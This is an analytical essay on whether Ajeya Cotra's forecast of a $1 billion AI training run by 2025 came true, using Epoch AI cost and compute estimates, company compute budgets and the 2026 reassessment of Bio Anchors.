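Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, in 2023 dollars, up to July 2026, when the record was in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. The known record was above Cottier and colleagues' trend line when Grok 4 appeared, but by July 2026 it was below the line, which reaches about $740 million in that month. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so a more expensive run could be missing. It is too early to tell whether the projection of $1 billion by the start of 2027 will prove correct.

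Companies' total spending on compute is far higher, but it also pays for experiments and for running finished models for customers:

- OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.
- Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports. In the whole of 2023 it had spent $433 million.

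A $1 billion final run would take 2% of OpenAI's budget for the year. These totals show that such a run was affordable in 2026, but not that anyone completed one.

### Does the method change the verdict on $1 billion?

Cotra's best guess of $1 billion is in 2020 dollars. US prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and mid-2025, so Grok 4 cost roughly $390 million in 2020 dollars. That is about two-fifths of the best guess and somewhat more than the $300 million in the conservative version of the forecast.

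| What counts as the cost | Highest estimate | $1 billion by 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $490 million (Grok 4) | No |
| Final run, rental price | $490 million (Grok 4) | Probably not |
| Purchase price of the hardware used | at least $1.2 billion (GPT-4.5) | Yes |
| One company's research compute for a year | $5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) | Yes |

The purchase price in the third row assumes that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 H100s, the smallest likely cluster, at about $30,600 per chip, including its share of the server and network. Cottier and colleagues' figures imply that unit price for the A100, an older and cheaper chip, so the real total was probably higher. They estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 had already cost $800 million.

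Cotra's forecast covered the compute for a single final training run, priced by the hour, so only the first two rows test it. Reports of billion-dollar clusters or research budgets correspond to the other two rows and don't show that the forecast came true.

The second row is less certain than the first because of Google. The two methods agree for Grok 4, but for Gemini Ultra the cloud price is more than six times the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs at cloud prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, the cost of Google's largest run would have risen from $192 million in December 2023 to $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. There is no published estimate to check this against. At amortised cost, the same run would cost less than $200 million.

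The margins of error don't exclude $1 billion either. Applying Cottier and colleagues' range for GPU-trained models to Grok 4 gives a cost between $150 million and $2 billion. Someone may also have completed a larger run without releasing the model. At $2 an hour, $1 billion pays for 500 million H100-hours, or 100,000 chips for almost seven months. OpenAI could afford that, but Denain and Wu think the company probably released its largest model of 2025 or built its unreleased commercial models on the same base.

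The forecast was most likely too high by a factor of about two and a half. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that is an error of about 13 months.

### The money that went to experiments

For the $1 billion figure, Cotra assumed that a whole project, including salaries, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run. OpenAI's spending in 2024 was at or above the top of that range. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute, and Denain and Wu put the final runs behind its released models at about $500 million. The $5 billion estimate is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, when spending for the last quarter was still a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research cost was spread over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over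 two years and therefore counted $2 billion for research.

This ratio of ten is for a whole company rather than a single project, and it excludes salaries. It also slightly understates the final runs' share of the computing, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

Still, it suggests that the forecast went wrong on the share of the budget that goes to final runs. A budget of $5 billion was enough for a $1 billion final run if the ratio of total budget to final-run cost was five, the middle of Cotra's range. OpenAI chose to spend most of it on other work, such as experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and basic research. Epoch AI expected the research budget to grow to about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. If OpenAI's final runs cost no more in total that year than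 in 2024, their share fell to less than 6%, whereas Cotra had expected it to rise.

### The same forecast in operations

In Cotra's model, dollars matter only for the compute they buy, and the original forecast of that compute was close. It put the affordable compute for a 2025 training run at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Cotra's 2022 price | Grok 4 |
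|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, 2020 dollars | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.39 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Training compute, FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Cotra expected spending to be two and a half times what it was and a dollar to buy about a third as much computing as it did, so the two errors nearly cancelled. The 2022 update left spending nearly unchanged but raised FLOP per dollar to three times Grok 4's figure. With those inputs, the compute forecast is more than seven times too high.

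Grok 4's FLOP total may be too high. To reach it in 246 million H100-hours, the chips would have had to run at 57% of their standard 16-bit peak, which is more than most developers have reported. At 40%, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure instead of slightly above it.

The growth rate also fits. Compute has to grow fivefold every year to get from AlphaStar's 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in January 2020 to 4 × 10²⁶ five years later. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the same rate for frontier language models since 2020.

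### What the 2026 reassessment says

By 2026, the forecast that Cotra built on these inputs looked far too slow, with a median date for transformative AI in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander judges that Cotra was "pretty close" on both willingness to spend and FLOP per dollar, which he calls an impressive achievement. He therefore doesn't attribute the forecast's error to its spending projections.

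The judgement draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox had checked a later model by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's, against Epoch AI's data and companies' plans, and Alexander argues that most of the results apply to Cotra's model too. They concern yearly growth:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Crox, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
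| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is the combined 3.6 divided by 1.3. Over five years, the shortfall in compute compounds to a factor of about 3.5, and the shortfall in algorithms to about 65. Cotra had based the algorithmic forecast mainly on one study of image classifiers, lowered the rate to allow for harder tasks, and said this was the least researched part of the model. Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, which gave a date of 2030.

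Alexander's verdict on spending doesn't test Cotra's $1 billion projection, because the essay defines willingness to spend as what companies will pay for chips and data centres, while Cotra meant the compute for one final run. OpenAI's research budget shows how much the two amounts can differ. The figure of 2.8 also can't describe Cotra's path to 2025, on which compute grows fivefold a year, so it must mostly reflect Davidson's model or the slower growth that Cotra expected after 2025.

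The difference in definition affects another of Alexander's points, that Cotra and Davidson ignored the length of training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much, so a forecast of spending per run already includes the effect of length, while a forecast of spending on chips leaves it out.

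The error in Cotra's projected spending level has little effect on the date of transformative AI. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, spending 40% of the projected amount delays that date by about five months.
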